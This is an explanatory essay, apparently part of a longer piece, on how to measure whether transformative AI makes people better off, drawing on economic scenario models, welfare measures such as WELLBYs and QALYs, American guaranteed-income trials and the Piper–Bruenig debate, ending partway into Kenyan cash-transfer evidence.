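# Choosing outcome measures for judging whether AI benefited people

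## Five ways to measure whether AI benefited people

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy on a scale comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined the term in 2016 by the size and speed of the change, not by what the systems can do. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets the threshold at productivity growth of at least three to five times the historical average, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025).

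Definitions of this kind concern how much changes but leave open whether people end up better off. An economy could pass the threshold with many of its members poorer or out of work. The same three economists, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, had taken up this point in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a 2024 draft of their agenda. They review indicators from computing power to interest rates and treat all of them as partial measures of social welfare, which is what ultimately matters. They define welfare to include health, happiness and meaning as well as material consumption. They call for new welfare metrics, partly because free digital services have a price of zero and therefore often a weight of zero in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year.

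An outcome measure is a quantity used to judge whether people's lives got better or worse. The choice of measure matters because the measures diverge in the most detailed recent projections for AI.

### Output, pay and jobs in Anthropic's scenarios

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, built a model of the US economy up to 2030 for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic. They ran it under three sets of assumptions, which they call modest, substantial and extreme. They do not assign these probabilities or offer them as predictions.

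The model divides work into many tasks. AI affects only tasks in "cognitive" occupations (managerial, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62.4 percent of American workers. When AI takes over a task, the income from it goes to the owners of capital, such as computers and data centres, but the worker keeps the task if AI only helps. People who lose cognitive jobs have to look for other work, for instance as electricians or care assistants, and unemployment rises because the search takes time. In the extreme scenario, AI affects about 30 percent of all tasks in the economy by 2030. It more than doubles productivity on those tasks, does 90 percent of them without a worker, and creates no new tasks for people.

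| Outcome in 2030 | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, % above the no-AI path | 0 | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32.4 |
| Average wage, % above the no-AI path | 0 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 9.7 |
| Wage in cognitive occupations, % | 0 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −11.5 |
| Wage in all other occupations, % | 0 | 1.1 | 5.9 | 33.6 |
| Total labour income, % | 0 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Total capital income, % | 0 | 3.1 | 18.9 | 81.4 |
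| Labour share of income, % | 60.0 | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |
| Unemployment, all workers, % | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers, % | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 17.9 |

In the extreme scenario, output is nearly a third higher than it would have been and the average wage is almost a tenth higher, but workers' total earnings barely change. This is because the average wage covers only people who still have a job, and about 8 percent fewer people do. Nearly all of the gain in output goes to the owners of capital, and the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, drops by 15 percentage points.

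The average wage also obscures a split among those who kept their jobs. Pay rises by a third outside the cognitive occupations but falls within them, and cognitive occupations made up more than three in five jobs in 2025. The rise in average wages is therefore a poor guide to what happened to most workers in this economy. Nearly every measure has this problem when reported as an average, because an average doesn't show how outcomes are distributed.

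Korinek and colleagues point out that the winners could compensate the losers. The economy gains almost three times what workers in cognitive occupations lose. Transfers worth about 9 percent of GDP, close to what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore those workers' income and still leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off. They add that no society has made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology. The share of the GDP gain needed for the transfer also depends on assumptions, and it rises to 84 percent in a variant where AI is only moderately productive, most of its use replaces workers, and the supply of capital responds slowly. Measured GDP would rise by the same amount whether or not anyone made the transfer.

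Rerunning the extreme scenario with the same AI but different speeds of wage adjustment shows the problem with relying on a single labour-market measure. If wages are fully flexible, cognitive pay ends up 42 percent below its no-AI path and cognitive unemployment stays at 2.6 percent. If wages are very sticky, cognitive pay ends up 2.8 percent above that path, but 24 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed. A government that judged AI by office workers' pay would count the second outcome as a modest success despite the high unemployment.

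The output and wage rows of the table compare 2030 with a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same people without the change under judgement, rather than with the past. Without AI, wages in the model grow by around 2 percent a year, or some 7 percent between mid-2026 and the start of 2030. Cognitive pay that is 11.5 percent below that path is therefore only about 5 percent below its mid-2026 level, so a worker who compared old and new payslips would notice less than half of the loss that AI caused. In the model's substantial scenario, AI holds pay back slightly, but the same worker would see a rise of almost 7 percent and have no reason to suspect any loss.

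The counterfactual is known here because the model specifies it. In the real economy nobody observes it, so analysts have to estimate it, usually from similar people or places that the change did not reach.

These figures deserve some caution. The model assumes that everyone within an occupational group earns the same wage and that a displaced worker who finds a job in the other group immediately earns that group's full wage, which makes displacement look less harmful than it is. The model also assigns no value to AI that people use at home. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language companion to the paper, reports unresolved objections from outside economists. Some doubt that occupations exposed to AI will shrink at all, and some regard the extreme scenario as a thought experiment. Other reviewers thought the modest scenario understates what is already visible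 in the data. The more important limit for choosing outcome measures is that the model was built to track income and employment, and has no variable for how people feel, how healthy they are, or what choices they have.

### The five families of measure

Economists usually measure benefit by income or consumption. Income is what a household receives, and consumption is the value of the goods and services it uses in a period. The usual statistics are GDP per head, which is an average, and median household income, which is the income of the household in the middle of the ranking. Consumption can be the better guide to living standards because people who lose income, for example by losing a job, can borrow or draw on savings to keep consuming nearly as much for a time.

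A dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, and the standard way to express this is log utility, u = ln(c), where c is a person's consumption, u is the resulting well-being, and ln is the natural logarithm. An extra $1,000 for someone living on $1,000 a year raises u by ln(2,000) − ln(1,000) = ln(2), or about 0.69. The same sum for someone living on $100,000 raises u by ln(1.01), or about 0.01. The money adds roughly seventy times as much well-being for the poorer person. Under log utility only proportional changes matter, so doubling anyone's consumption adds about 0.69.

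The curve need not bend at exactly that rate. Economists measure the bend with the elasticity of marginal utility, µ. One more dollar adds well-being in proportion to 1/c^µ, and µ = 1 gives the logarithm. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), a February supplement to the British government's manual for weighing the costs and benefits of policies, assumes a value of 1.0 and cites published estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. At 1.5, the extra $1,000 does nearly 600 times as much for the poorer person, so a small change in µ can greatly change how much gains to the rich should count.

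Governments watch employment measures more closely than any others except GDP. The usual ones are the employment rate (the share of adults with a job) and the unemployment rate. The unemployment rate leaves out anyone who has stopped looking for work, so it can stay low while employment falls. A fall in employment is also not obviously bad. As the economist Ioana Marinescu notes in *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, basic models of labour supply treat work as a burden that wages compensate for, so on that view a society that keeps its income and sheds its jobs has gained. Marinescu thinks the evidence points the other way for people who lose their jobs, since their death rates rise. Retirees and people who are out of work against their will also count equally as "not employed", though according to the 2024 agenda of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, retirees often become more satisfied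 with their lives while the others become less so.

Subjective well-being is how people rate their own lives or feelings when asked. The most common statistic is average life satisfaction, which comes from asking people how satisfied they are with their lives overall, from 0 to 10. Results vary with the question. In the last quarter of 2025, the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that 4.9 percent of adults reported low life satisfaction, 3.9 percent felt that what they did was of little worth, and 23.6 percent reported high anxiety.

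Researchers compare policies using the WELLBY, or well-being-adjusted life year. One WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale, for one person, for one year. A programme that raises the life satisfaction of 20 people by half a point for two years produces 20 WELLBYs. OECD's *The WELLBY well-being valuation method in the United Kingdom* gives the British government's standard value as £13,000 per WELLBY, which would make the programme worth £260,000. That figure comes from a range. According to the background paper for HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal*, officials based the lower end on the value they already placed on a year of healthy life, and the upper end on estimates of what people would pay for greater life satisfaction. The Centre for Economic Performance at the London School of Economics puts the value at £15,920 in 2024 prices.

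Adding up WELLBYs relies on a moral theory. The What Works Centre for Wellbeing's *Wellbeing in policy* (2020) explains that it counts every individual equally and values every point on the scale equally, so lifting someone from 2 to 3 counts for exactly as much as lifting someone else from 8 to 9. Many people would give priority to the person at 2, and economists also dispute whether a "7" means the same thing to different people or in different decades.

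Capabilities are what a person is really able to do and be, whether or not they choose it. The idea comes from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, who explained it by comparing someone who fasts with someone who starves. Both eat too little, so a survey of calories would give them the same score. But the person who fasts could eat and the starving person cannot, and Sen thinks an account of how well their lives are going has to include this difference. The retirees and the unemployed differ in the same way, though less severely.

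No single statistic is standard for measuring people's options, because options are harder to observe than outcomes. The best-known attempt is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. Researchers can also survey people about their options directly, for instance by asking workers whether they could afford to leave a bad job.

Health has the most settled statistics, especially death rates and life expectancy. Its unit for comparing treatments is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which equals one year of life in full health. A year in poorer health counts as a fraction, so ten years at a quality of 0.7 make seven QALYs. *Cost-effectiveness and policy choice*, a textbook chapter, describes how England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence decides on treatments by their cost per QALY, with a ceiling of about $40,000.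 The chapter proposes judging public spending similarly, by cost per WELLBY. The QALY covers only health, so it doesn't count the wages a patient earns after a drug lets them return to work.

HM Treasury discounts most future benefits at 3.5 percent a year, partly because richer future people will get less out of an extra pound. It discounts health benefits at only 1.5 percent because it assumes that an extra year of life does not lose its value as incomes rise. By this reasoning, if AI made people much richer, gains in health would matter more relative to further gains in income.

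Some of the five families measure means, and others measure something closer to ends. Income is a means because people want it for what it buys. Marinescu calls it a "fundamental instrument" for getting whatever a person wants, but notes that it does not move reliably with the other things people care about. Across countries, life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, while the share of people who find meaning or purpose in their lives falls. Health and satisfaction look more like ends, although health is also a means to most other things. Employment is harder to classify. If a job matters only for the pay, a cheque can replace it, but Marinescu thinks jobs also provide happiness and meaning, which she expects to be harder to replace than income. If she is right, measuring income alone would overstate how well a generous transfer programme had compensated people for their jobs.

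### An invented economy of 100 adults

The following table describes an invented economy of 100 adults before and after the arrival of transformative AI. The figures don't come from any dataset or forecast.

| Family | Statistic | Before AI | After AI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income and consumption | Output per head | 100 | 130 | Better |
| Income and consumption | Median income | 80 | 76 | Worse |
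| Employment | Adults employed | 60 | 54 | Worse |
| Employment | Adults unemployed | 3 | 4 | Worse |
| Subjective well-being | Average life satisfaction (0–10) | 6.8 | 6.8 | No change |
| Capabilities | Share able to leave a bad job without hardship | 70% | 64% | Worse |
| Health | Deaths per 1,000 adults a year | 9.0 | 8.7 | Better |

Even within the income family, output per head rises by 30 percent while the median falls by 5 percent. This can happen when the gains go to a few people. For example, suppose all output reaches the 100 adults as income. If ninety of them go from 80 to 76 and the other ten go from 280 to 616, the result matches both rows of the table.

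Log utility (µ = 1) gives each dollar lost by the ninety more weight than each dollar gained by the ten. Average utility still rises by about 0.03, because the ten more than doubled their incomes while the ninety lost only a twentieth of theirs. At a µ of 1.3 the gains and losses almost exactly cancel, and at 1.5 average utility falls. All three values appear in the Treasury's guidance as plausible, so two careful analysts with the same income data could reach opposite conclusions about whether AI made this society better off, without either making a mistake.

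The employment rows differ mostly in how large a change they show. Six fewer people have jobs, but only one more counts as unemployed, because the other five have stopped looking for work. The unemployment rate goes from 4.8% to 6.9%, a rise that looks like an ordinary recession, even though the economy has lost a tenth of its jobs.

Average life satisfaction has not changed, so counting WELLBYs would give the transformation a score of zero. That could mean that nobody's life satisfaction changed, or equally that the ten winners each gained 0.9 points and the other ninety people each lost 0.1.

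Measures of satisfaction and income may miss the fall in the capabilities row. People who could once have left a bad employer no longer can, perhaps because there are fewer jobs to go to. People who like their employer have also lost that option, and may not have noticed.

Health improves, but by too little to detect in a population this small. A drop of 0.3 deaths per 1,000 adults a year is one fewer death every 33 years among 100 adults. If each adult stood for a million, it would be 30,000 fewer deaths a year. Readers will disagree about whether this outweighs everything else in the table. Any overall verdict needs a rule for combining the rows, and someone who chooses the rule after seeing the table can choose one that gives the verdict they want.

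Even the individual verdicts are provisional, because the table compares outcomes before and after AI and doesn't show what would have happened without it. If better treatment for heart disease would have brought deaths down to 8.5 per 1,000 without AI, then AI caused extra deaths even though the death rate fell. If an ageing workforce would have pulled the median income down to 74 without AI, then AI raised the income of the person in the middle, who is still poorer than before and may well blame AI.

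## American guaranteed-income trials and the dispute over their outcomes

A randomised trial supplies the counterfactual that the invented economy lacked. Researchers decide by lottery who receives something, and the people who lose the lottery show how the winners would have fared without it. Trials of guaranteed income, meaning regular cash that recipients can spend however they like, therefore give unusually clear evidence on how extra money affects work, health and reported happiness. The Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* (2026) counts more than 250 guaranteed-income pilots that have run in 40 American states. The Milbank Memorial Fund's *Money for Nothing* identifies the OpenResearch trial as the largest randomised one.

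### The OpenResearch trial

OpenResearch is a non-profit research group backed by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Altman has often said that some form of basic income may become necessary as AI replaces workers, and that belief drove the project, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*.

From November 2020 to October 2023, two charities paid 1,000 people $1,000 a month and 2,000 people $50 a month, with the amounts assigned by lottery. Participants were aged 21 to 40, lived in northern Texas or northern Illinois, and had household incomes of no more than three times the federal poverty line. Those incomes averaged about $29,900 in 2019, so the larger payment equaled about 40 percent of that average. Ninety-six percent of participants answered the last main survey.

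*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) combined surveys and phone diaries with the earnings records that employers file with state unemployment-insurance offices. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) added food diaries, blood tests and death records. The researchers revised both papers in January 2026, and the table uses the revised figures.

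Some effects are given in standard deviations (SD), a measure of spread that lets readers compare outcomes measured on different scales. One SD of height among adult men is about 7 centimetres, so an effect of 0.02 SD corresponds to a height difference of just over a millimetre. The "largest plausible gain" is the top of the 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data.

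| Family | Outcome | $1,000 group compared with $50 group |
|---|---|---|
| Income and consumption | Recipient's income, payments excluded | $1,800 a year lower |
| Income and consumption | Household income, payments excluded | $3,200 a year lower |
| Income and consumption | Reported spending | $284 a month higher |
| Employment | Share with a job | 4.1 points lower |
| Employment | Hours worked | 1.3 a week fewer |
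| Employment | Job quality | No change; largest plausible gain 0.022 SD |
| Health | Physical health | No change; largest plausible gain 0.02 SD |
| Health | Mental health, all years | No change; largest plausible gain 0.03 SD |
| Health | Any emergency visit in the past year | 2.6 points higher |
| Health | Hospital stays per person per year | 0.053 higher (about 23%) |
| Subjective well-being | Life satisfaction, satisfaction with parts of life, and mood | Higher in year 1, then no different |

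Recipients got $11,400 a year more in payments than the control group. Their households earned about $3,200 a year less, or 28 cents less for each extra dollar, so they came out roughly $8,200 ahead.

The estimated 4.1 percentage point fall in employment is uncertain because it pools two very different estimates, 2.3 points from recipients' own answers and 6.6 from payroll records. University of Chicago Urban Labs' *OpenResearch Unconditional Income Study (ORUS)* (2024), an early summary that relied mostly on surveys, had put the fall at two points. Payroll records miss some gig and contract work, which could exaggerate the fall, but Vivalt and colleagues found no sign that recipients had moved into such work. Recipients' partners cut their hours by about as much as recipients did.

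Most of the freed time went to leisure. Recipients did not spend measurably more time on childcare, exercise, job search or self-improvement. Their average spell out of work lengthened from 7.8 months to 8.6, but they did not end up in the better jobs that advocates of cash had hoped it would let people hold out for. Vivalt and colleagues asked 35 questions about pay, stability, training, treatment by managers and other aspects of work, and the answers hardly differed between the groups. Recipients' average hourly pay was 13 cents lower, and an increase of more than 58 cents does not fit the data.

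Recipients reported spending about 30 cents of each extra dollar. After also counting 28 cents of lost earnings and a tiny change in net worth, the researchers could not trace the remaining 44 cents. They suspect unreported purchases, since the main US spending survey captures only about 73 percent of comparable spending in the national statistics. Savings and debts both rose. Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets*, conclude that the payments raised spending and improved financial health in the short term but may not have lastingly improved the financial position of young, low-income households.

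Health results fell furthest short of expectations. In the control group, richer people were healthier. If income had caused that whole difference, the payments should have improved self-reported physical health by about 0.08 standard deviations. The largest gain consistent with the data is a quarter of that. Economists the researchers polled in 2022 had also been too optimistic, on average, about recipients' self-rated health, exercise and visits to a family doctor.

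Hospital use is hard to interpret as an outcome. Recipients went to hospitals and emergency departments more often, and a government that treated fewer visits as a sign of better health would count this as harm. Miller and colleagues suggest that recipients may have gone more often because they could better afford their share of the bill. But recipients also drank alcohol more often, although fewer said drinking interfered with their responsibilities. The researchers cannot rule out that the payments led to more emergencies.

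Every measured component of subjective well-being rose in the first year. By the second year the gains were smaller and no longer statistically significant, and by the end the estimates were slightly negative, though indistinguishable from zero. Stress and access to enough food followed the same pattern. Vivalt and colleagues note that a one-year study might have led them to a different conclusion about well-being. Their pre-analysis plan (a public document, filed before researchers see the data, that fixes what they will test) gave the first year only 20 percent of the weight in the monthly surveys, so their combined estimates also reflect the later years more than the first.

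The estimated value of the early gain depends on the measure used. Suppose the payments raised life satisfaction by 0.2 points for one year only. Each recipient would have gained 0.2 WELLBYs, worth £2,600 at the British government's standard value, or about a tenth of the $34,200 in extra payments. Vivalt and colleagues instead assume that a dollar is worth a dollar to the recipient. Since recipients' lower earnings cost the government only about 4 cents in tax per dollar paid out, they calculate that each dollar of public money buys nearly a dollar of benefit.

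A further paper, *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* (Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues, 2026), looked at the rest of the household. It reports that some indicators of violence between partners fell, particularly for women, but few of these results remain statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. It also reports some suggestive evidence of better relationships, and no overall effect on whether households stayed together. That last result matters because the first analyses of older American cash experiments had suggested that the money broke up marriages. Those older results are now in doubt. Dolan (2026), in *Newly unearthed records rewrite the history of North America's basic income experiments*, reports that a re-analysis using newly digitised archives overturns the accepted findings on work hours, divorce and happiness.

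### Mothers, Compton households and homeless people in Denver

Other trials paid less or enrolled people in different circumstances. In Baby's First Years, researchers recruited 1,000 low-income mothers shortly after they gave birth, at hospitals in New York, New Orleans, Omaha and Minnesota's Twin Cities. A lottery gave 400 of them $333 a month, on a debit card labelled "4MyBaby", and the other 600 got $20 a month. The payments began in 2018 and 2019 and were to last six years.

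The journalist Kelsey Piper summarised the results in *Giving people money helped less than I thought it would*, published in The Argument. The larger payment did not reduce mothers' stress or depression or improve their health, and it had no effect on children's health or development. Mothers spent slightly more on their children, and an early analysis that Miller and colleagues cite found that the children ate more fresh produce.

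In September 2026 the trial produced a more encouraging result. Researchers estimated children's biological ageing from chemical marks that regulate how their genes work. *Cash transfers to mothers with low income may slow biological aging*, a notice from Duke University's population research institute (DUPRI), reports that the larger payments shifted one such indicator slightly in a direction associated with better adult health. Because a lottery decided who received the larger payments, it is reasonable to attribute the shift to the money. However, the indicator only predicts later health, and a trial that tracks so many outcomes will produce a few favourable differences by chance.

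*Household Responses to Guaranteed Income* (Balakrishnan, Chan and colleagues, 2024) compared 695 households in Compton, California, that received about $500 a month for two years with 1,402 that did not. Half of the recipients got their money twice a month and half got it every quarter, to test whether timing mattered. Piper reports no significant effects on work, assets, psychological well-being, financial security or food insecurity, although recipients paid off some debt. Their income from other sources fell by an average of $333 a month, so they were only about $167 a month better off. Vivalt and colleagues note that the recipients' consumption also fell. Because the programme raised disposable income only a little and did not raise spending, it was unlikely to make recipients much happier. The trial is therefore weaker evidence about the effects of being richer than the $500 payments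 suggest.

The Denver Basic Income Project paid one group of homeless people $1,000 a month, a second group $6,500 at the start and then $500 a month, and a control group $50 a month. By the end, 44 percent of the first group, 48 percent of the second and 43 percent of the control group had found housing, according to The Argument. The project's website reported "significant improvements in housing outcomes" for all payment groups. This was accurate as a before-and-after comparison, but the control group improved about as much as the group on $1,000 a month, so most of the improvement would have happened without the larger payments.

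The extra five percentage points in the lump-sum group could be a real benefit or chance. A trial needs roughly 1,550 people in each group to tell 43 percent from 48 percent reliably, and the Denver trial was much smaller. Its result is compatible with a modest benefit from a lump sum but gives little support for one.

A trial in Chelsea, Massachusetts, did find a benefit. A lottery selected about 2,000 people to receive up to $400 a month during the worst part of the pandemic, and recipients went to emergency departments and hospitals much less often, especially for mental health and substance abuse. In Michigan Public's *Giving people cash can reduce ER visits, hospitalizations, study finds* (2024), Sumit Agarwal, who led the study, attributes the drop to relief from financial stress. But Miller and colleagues note that a survey of participants in the same programme found no change in self-reported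 physical or mental health. Chelsea's payments lasted only nine months, which fits the first-year relief in the OpenResearch trial. However, OpenResearch recipients used more hospital care while Chelsea's used less, and nobody has settled why.

A guaranteed-income programme in Los Angeles paid people $1,000 a month for a year. Six months after the payments ended, recipients who had previously experienced partner violence reported less of it. Recipients as a whole reported more psychological distress than the control group. Whether the programme worked depends on which of these outcomes counts for more, and on whether that was decided beforehand.

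### Piper, Bruenig and the purpose of cash

Piper's 2025 article reported that the large trials found almost none of the lasting improvements in health, stress, children's development or jobs that Piper had expected from monthly payments. Piper argued that cash works best in emergencies and for narrower groups, such as pregnant women and victims of domestic violence, and did not conclude that money leaves people no better off. In Piper's view, ending long-term poverty would require better schools, health care and housing. Piper also complained that favourable results from small pilots spread much more widely than disappointing results from large trials.

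Matt Bruenig, a columnist at the same magazine, objected in Bruenig and Piper's *Mad Libs* that Piper had measured the wrong things. Bruenig argues that the welfare state exists to provide income to people who cannot get it from work, such as children, pensioners, disabled people and the unemployed. By Bruenig's account, these groups and carers make up about half the population at any time. Bruenig says the welfare state also exists to narrow inequality, give workers a refuge from the labour market, and make people less dependent on their families. To illustrate the objection, Bruenig imagines a researcher reporting that, after four years of cheques, the pensioner still has no job and the paralysed woman still cannot walk.

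Bruenig argues that cash has an excellent record when judged by its effect on poverty. The poverty rate among older Americans fell from 35 percent to 10 percent as Social Security pensions expanded. A temporary increase in child benefits halved child poverty in 2021, and child poverty doubled when the increase expired. Bruenig adds that poverty is mostly temporary, since only 42 percent of the people who were poor in 2022 were still poor in 2023. A programme can therefore do its job by supporting people while they are poor, even if it never changes them.

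A cheque automatically raises the recipient's measured income by its full amount unless the recipient earns less as a result, so the useful measure is how much of that increase remains. By that measure, the trials are relevant to Bruenig's case. OpenResearch households kept about 72 cents of each extra dollar, and Compton households kept about a third. The figures are weak evidence about pensions or disability benefits, because few of those recipients could replace a cheque with wages.

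Bruenig also offered Finland as a counterexample. Its government ran a randomised experiment with cash payments, and recipients reported more trust in others, higher life satisfaction, better health and concentration, more confidence in the future, and less stress. Bruenig considers the Finnish experiment properly random because the state could enrol people without asking them, whereas American trials rely on volunteers.

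The criticism that the American trials relied on volunteers is overstated. Researchers held the lottery among people who had already volunteered, so the comparison between winners and losers is fair. Relying on volunteers only makes it harder to know whether the results would hold for people who would never have applied. Compulsory enrolment fixes that problem, but the outcomes Bruenig lists are survey answers, and people enrolled by law can still decline to answer a survey. Bruenig also gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to say whether the Finnish gains would have been visible in an American trial.

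Piper accepted the Finnish results but replied that American payments had not produced similar ones, and that Congress cannot turn the United States into Finland by passing a law. Piper thinks the practical question is where the next dollar does most good. Answering it requires "a measurable criterion for success", a point at which supporters would admit that a programme had fallen short and try something else.

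The poverty figures Piper cites show why the criterion has to be specific. On the same measure, government transfers reduced the share of Americans in poverty from 24 to 22.5 percent in 1969 and from 22 to 11 percent in 2023. Piper finds this disappointing because the pre-transfer rate fell only two points while federal transfers grew from 4.8 to about 12 percent of GDP. Bruenig could reply that transfers removed 1.5 points of poverty in 1969 and 11 points in 2023. Both rates can be measured, and the disagreement is about whether cash should make people able to do without it.

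Most of Bruenig's aims are also measurable, as Piper points out. A supporter of cash could commit in advance to a target for the poverty rate after transfers, or for household income in a bad year. Bruenig's objection holds against judging cash by body mass index or test scores when its purpose was to support people's incomes, but a programme still needs a test that it could fail. The choice between Bruenig's and Piper's standards would matter a lot if AI displaced many workers and the government replaced their pay. A cheque that restored everyone's income would have achieved most of its purpose by Bruenig's standard, but it might look like an expensive failure by Piper's if health and happiness did not improve.

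### Whether averages hide the gains

Miller suggested to Piper that the results were flat because recipients used the money in different ways. If one buys a car, another takes a holiday and another spends the money on the children, the average shows little on any one measure. Vivalt and colleagues raise a related problem with their own spending data. They capped the highest 1 percent of answers to keep a few extreme values from dominating, but varied needs would produce exactly such large, unusual purchases. When they compared median spending without the cap, the gap between the groups rose from $284 to $341 a month.

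The arithmetic partly supports Miller. If a tenth of recipients gain 0.3 SD on some outcome, a substantial improvement, and nobody else changes, the average effect is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 SD.

With 1,000 recipients and 2,000 controls, the standard error of the difference, meaning the typical gap that chance alone produces, is √(1/1,000 + 1/2,000), or about 0.039 standard deviations (SD). Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the 5 percent significance level, which requires an effect about 2.8 times the standard error, or 0.11 SD here. A trial of this size would detect an average effect of 0.03 SD only about one time in eight, and would need some 39,000 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

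Adjusting for data collected before the payments started makes the estimate more precise. If people's earlier answers predict half of the variation in their later ones, the threshold falls to about 0.08 SD, which is still more than twice the effect in the example.

However, this calculation applies to a single question. The OpenResearch indices average many related questions, whose random errors partly cancel, so they can rule out much smaller effects. The largest plausible gain in physical health was 0.02 SD, so if nobody got worse, at most about one recipient in fifteen could have gained 0.3 SD. The limit is about one in fourteen for job quality and one in ten for mental health. The example of a tenth of recipients is therefore barely consistent with the mental health data and inconsistent with the physical health data.

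These limits do not apply to one version of the argument, in which everyone gains but each in a different part of life. If a different tenth of recipients improved by 0.3 SD in each of ten areas, every recipient would be better off somewhere, but the average on each measure would rise by only 0.03 SD. Some of those areas, such as visits to ageing grandparents or help for a friend in trouble, might not be on any questionnaire. OpenResearch's *Unconditional Cash Study* (2024) leans towards this reading, describing 3,000 participants with 3,000 different stories and a rise in the money that recipients gave to others.

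Life satisfaction is the natural check for hidden gains because people rating it can take into account whatever matters to them. Someone who bought a car and someone who took a holiday should both report a higher number, so their gains would add up instead of being diluted. If a gain of 0.3 SD in one area raised life satisfaction by a third as much, the average would rise by 0.1 SD, close to what even a single question could detect. The average did not visibly rise after the first year. But if only a tenth of the gain carried over, the rise would be 0.03 SD and could easily have gone unnoticed. Flat life satisfaction is therefore good evidence against large hidden gains but weak evidence against small ones.

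Recipients also spent their money in different ways in the first year, yet the averages showed lower stress, better access to food and higher well-being. Averaging therefore cannot explain why the gains disappeared, unless spending became far more varied in the second year.

Vivalt and colleagues think the pattern fits the "hedonic treadmill", the idea that people get used to better circumstances and return to their earlier level of happiness. Miller and colleagues suggest that recipients had taken on higher rent and debt payments that became hard to keep up, that relatives may have pressed them to share, or that they were worried about the cash transfers ending. The last explanation is the least convincing, since most of the gain had gone by the second year, with a year or more of transfers still to come. The first year also overlapped with the pandemic, when an extra $1,000 may have mattered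 more.

Another gap is spillovers, the effects on people who did not receive the money. A trial that pays scattered individuals cannot measure what happens when a whole town has more to spend. Piper concedes that paying entire communities, as cash trials in Kenya have done, might capture benefits the American designs miss.

### Whether working less is a loss

The OpenResearch payments reduced the share of recipients with a job by 4.1 percentage points, which counts as harm if the outcome measure is employment. Vivalt and colleagues point out that nobody forced recipients to work less. The payments had no conditions and did not shrink as earnings rose, so recipients could work the same hours and keep all of the money. Those who worked less preferred the extra time to the wages, and the researchers ask policymakers to take that choice seriously.

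Sen's distinction between fasting and starving applies here. The employment rate falls by the same amount whether a recipient quits because $1,000 a month makes it affordable or loses the job to software. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to ask people who stopped working whether they could have continued. The OpenResearch trial comes close to answering this question only because its design rules out most other explanations.

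Still, several findings make it difficult to call the reduction in hours a clear gain. Recipients' reported well-being did not stay above the control group's, as it might have if they had valued their new leisure highly. Recipients were also 4.2 percentage points more likely to report a disability than the control group, where the rate was 31 percent, so some may have stopped working for reasons other than wanting free time. That difference had faded by the last survey. Most of the fall in hours came from people leaving their main job rather than working a shorter week. Before the trial, 44 percent of participants with a job had said they would prefer more or fewer hours, so some may have wanted to work a little less and found that the only way was to quit.

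The lost earnings also affected others, because recipients produced less and paid slightly less tax, and they did not spend the time on training or care that might have made up for it. Younger people account for much of the reduction, with those in their twenties cutting back more than those in their thirties. People in their twenties may have studied more, but the increase in education is too uncertain to explain the gap. Miller told Piper that it was hard to believe more income could make people worse off ("That would mean that recessions are good"), and recipients did consume more.

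The trial is a poor guide to mass displacement by AI because its payments supplemented wages that most recipients went on earning, in a labour market where pay for low-income workers was rising fast. Someone who lost a $50,000 salary and received $12,000 a year would face a large fall in income and would not have chosen to leave the job. The trial's recipients could also return to work. They searched harder for jobs towards the end, and after the payments stopped, the gap in employment narrowed and was no longer statistically significant.

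## Cash against therapy in East Africa

Cash has done better in rural Kenya than in the United States. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives money to poor households without conditions, has worked there with economists who choose the recipients by lottery. Recipients spent more, owned more and reported better lives long after the money arrived. Whether cash was the best use of a donor's money depends on the outcome measure. For the same money, group therapy for depression may raise life satisfaction more, and mosquito nets save more lives.

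### What GiveDirectly's transfers changed

Haushofer and Shapiro (2016), in *The Short-term Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers to the Poor*, randomly chose which villages, and which households within them, would receive cash. They also varied the amount, whether it came at once or monthly, and whether the wife or the husband received it. Monthly household consumption rose 22 percent, from $158 to $193, in dollars adjusted for Kenyan prices. Psychological well-being also rose, but average levels of cortisol, a hormone the body releases under stress, did not change. Orkin and Ridley, in *Psychology and Cash Transfers*, call cortisol an imperfect proxy for mental health, so its lack of change is only weak evidence that recipients overstated their well-being to please the interviewers.

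A much larger study, *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022), tested how cash affects the recipients' neighbours. It covered 653 villages in Siaya County, where GiveDirectly paid about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 households with thatched roofs, its test for poverty. The sum equalled three quarters of what such a household spent in a year. The researchers picked the villages at random and varied the share that got money in each area: two thirds in some, one third in others. Comparing areas that received more cash with those that received less shows the spillovers.

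About eighteen months after the payments began, recipients were spending $339 a year more than they would have without the programme, in price-adjusted dollars. Households that received no cash were spending $335 more, a rise of 13 percent. A researcher who compared recipients only with their unpaid neighbours could have concluded that the cash had no effect on spending.

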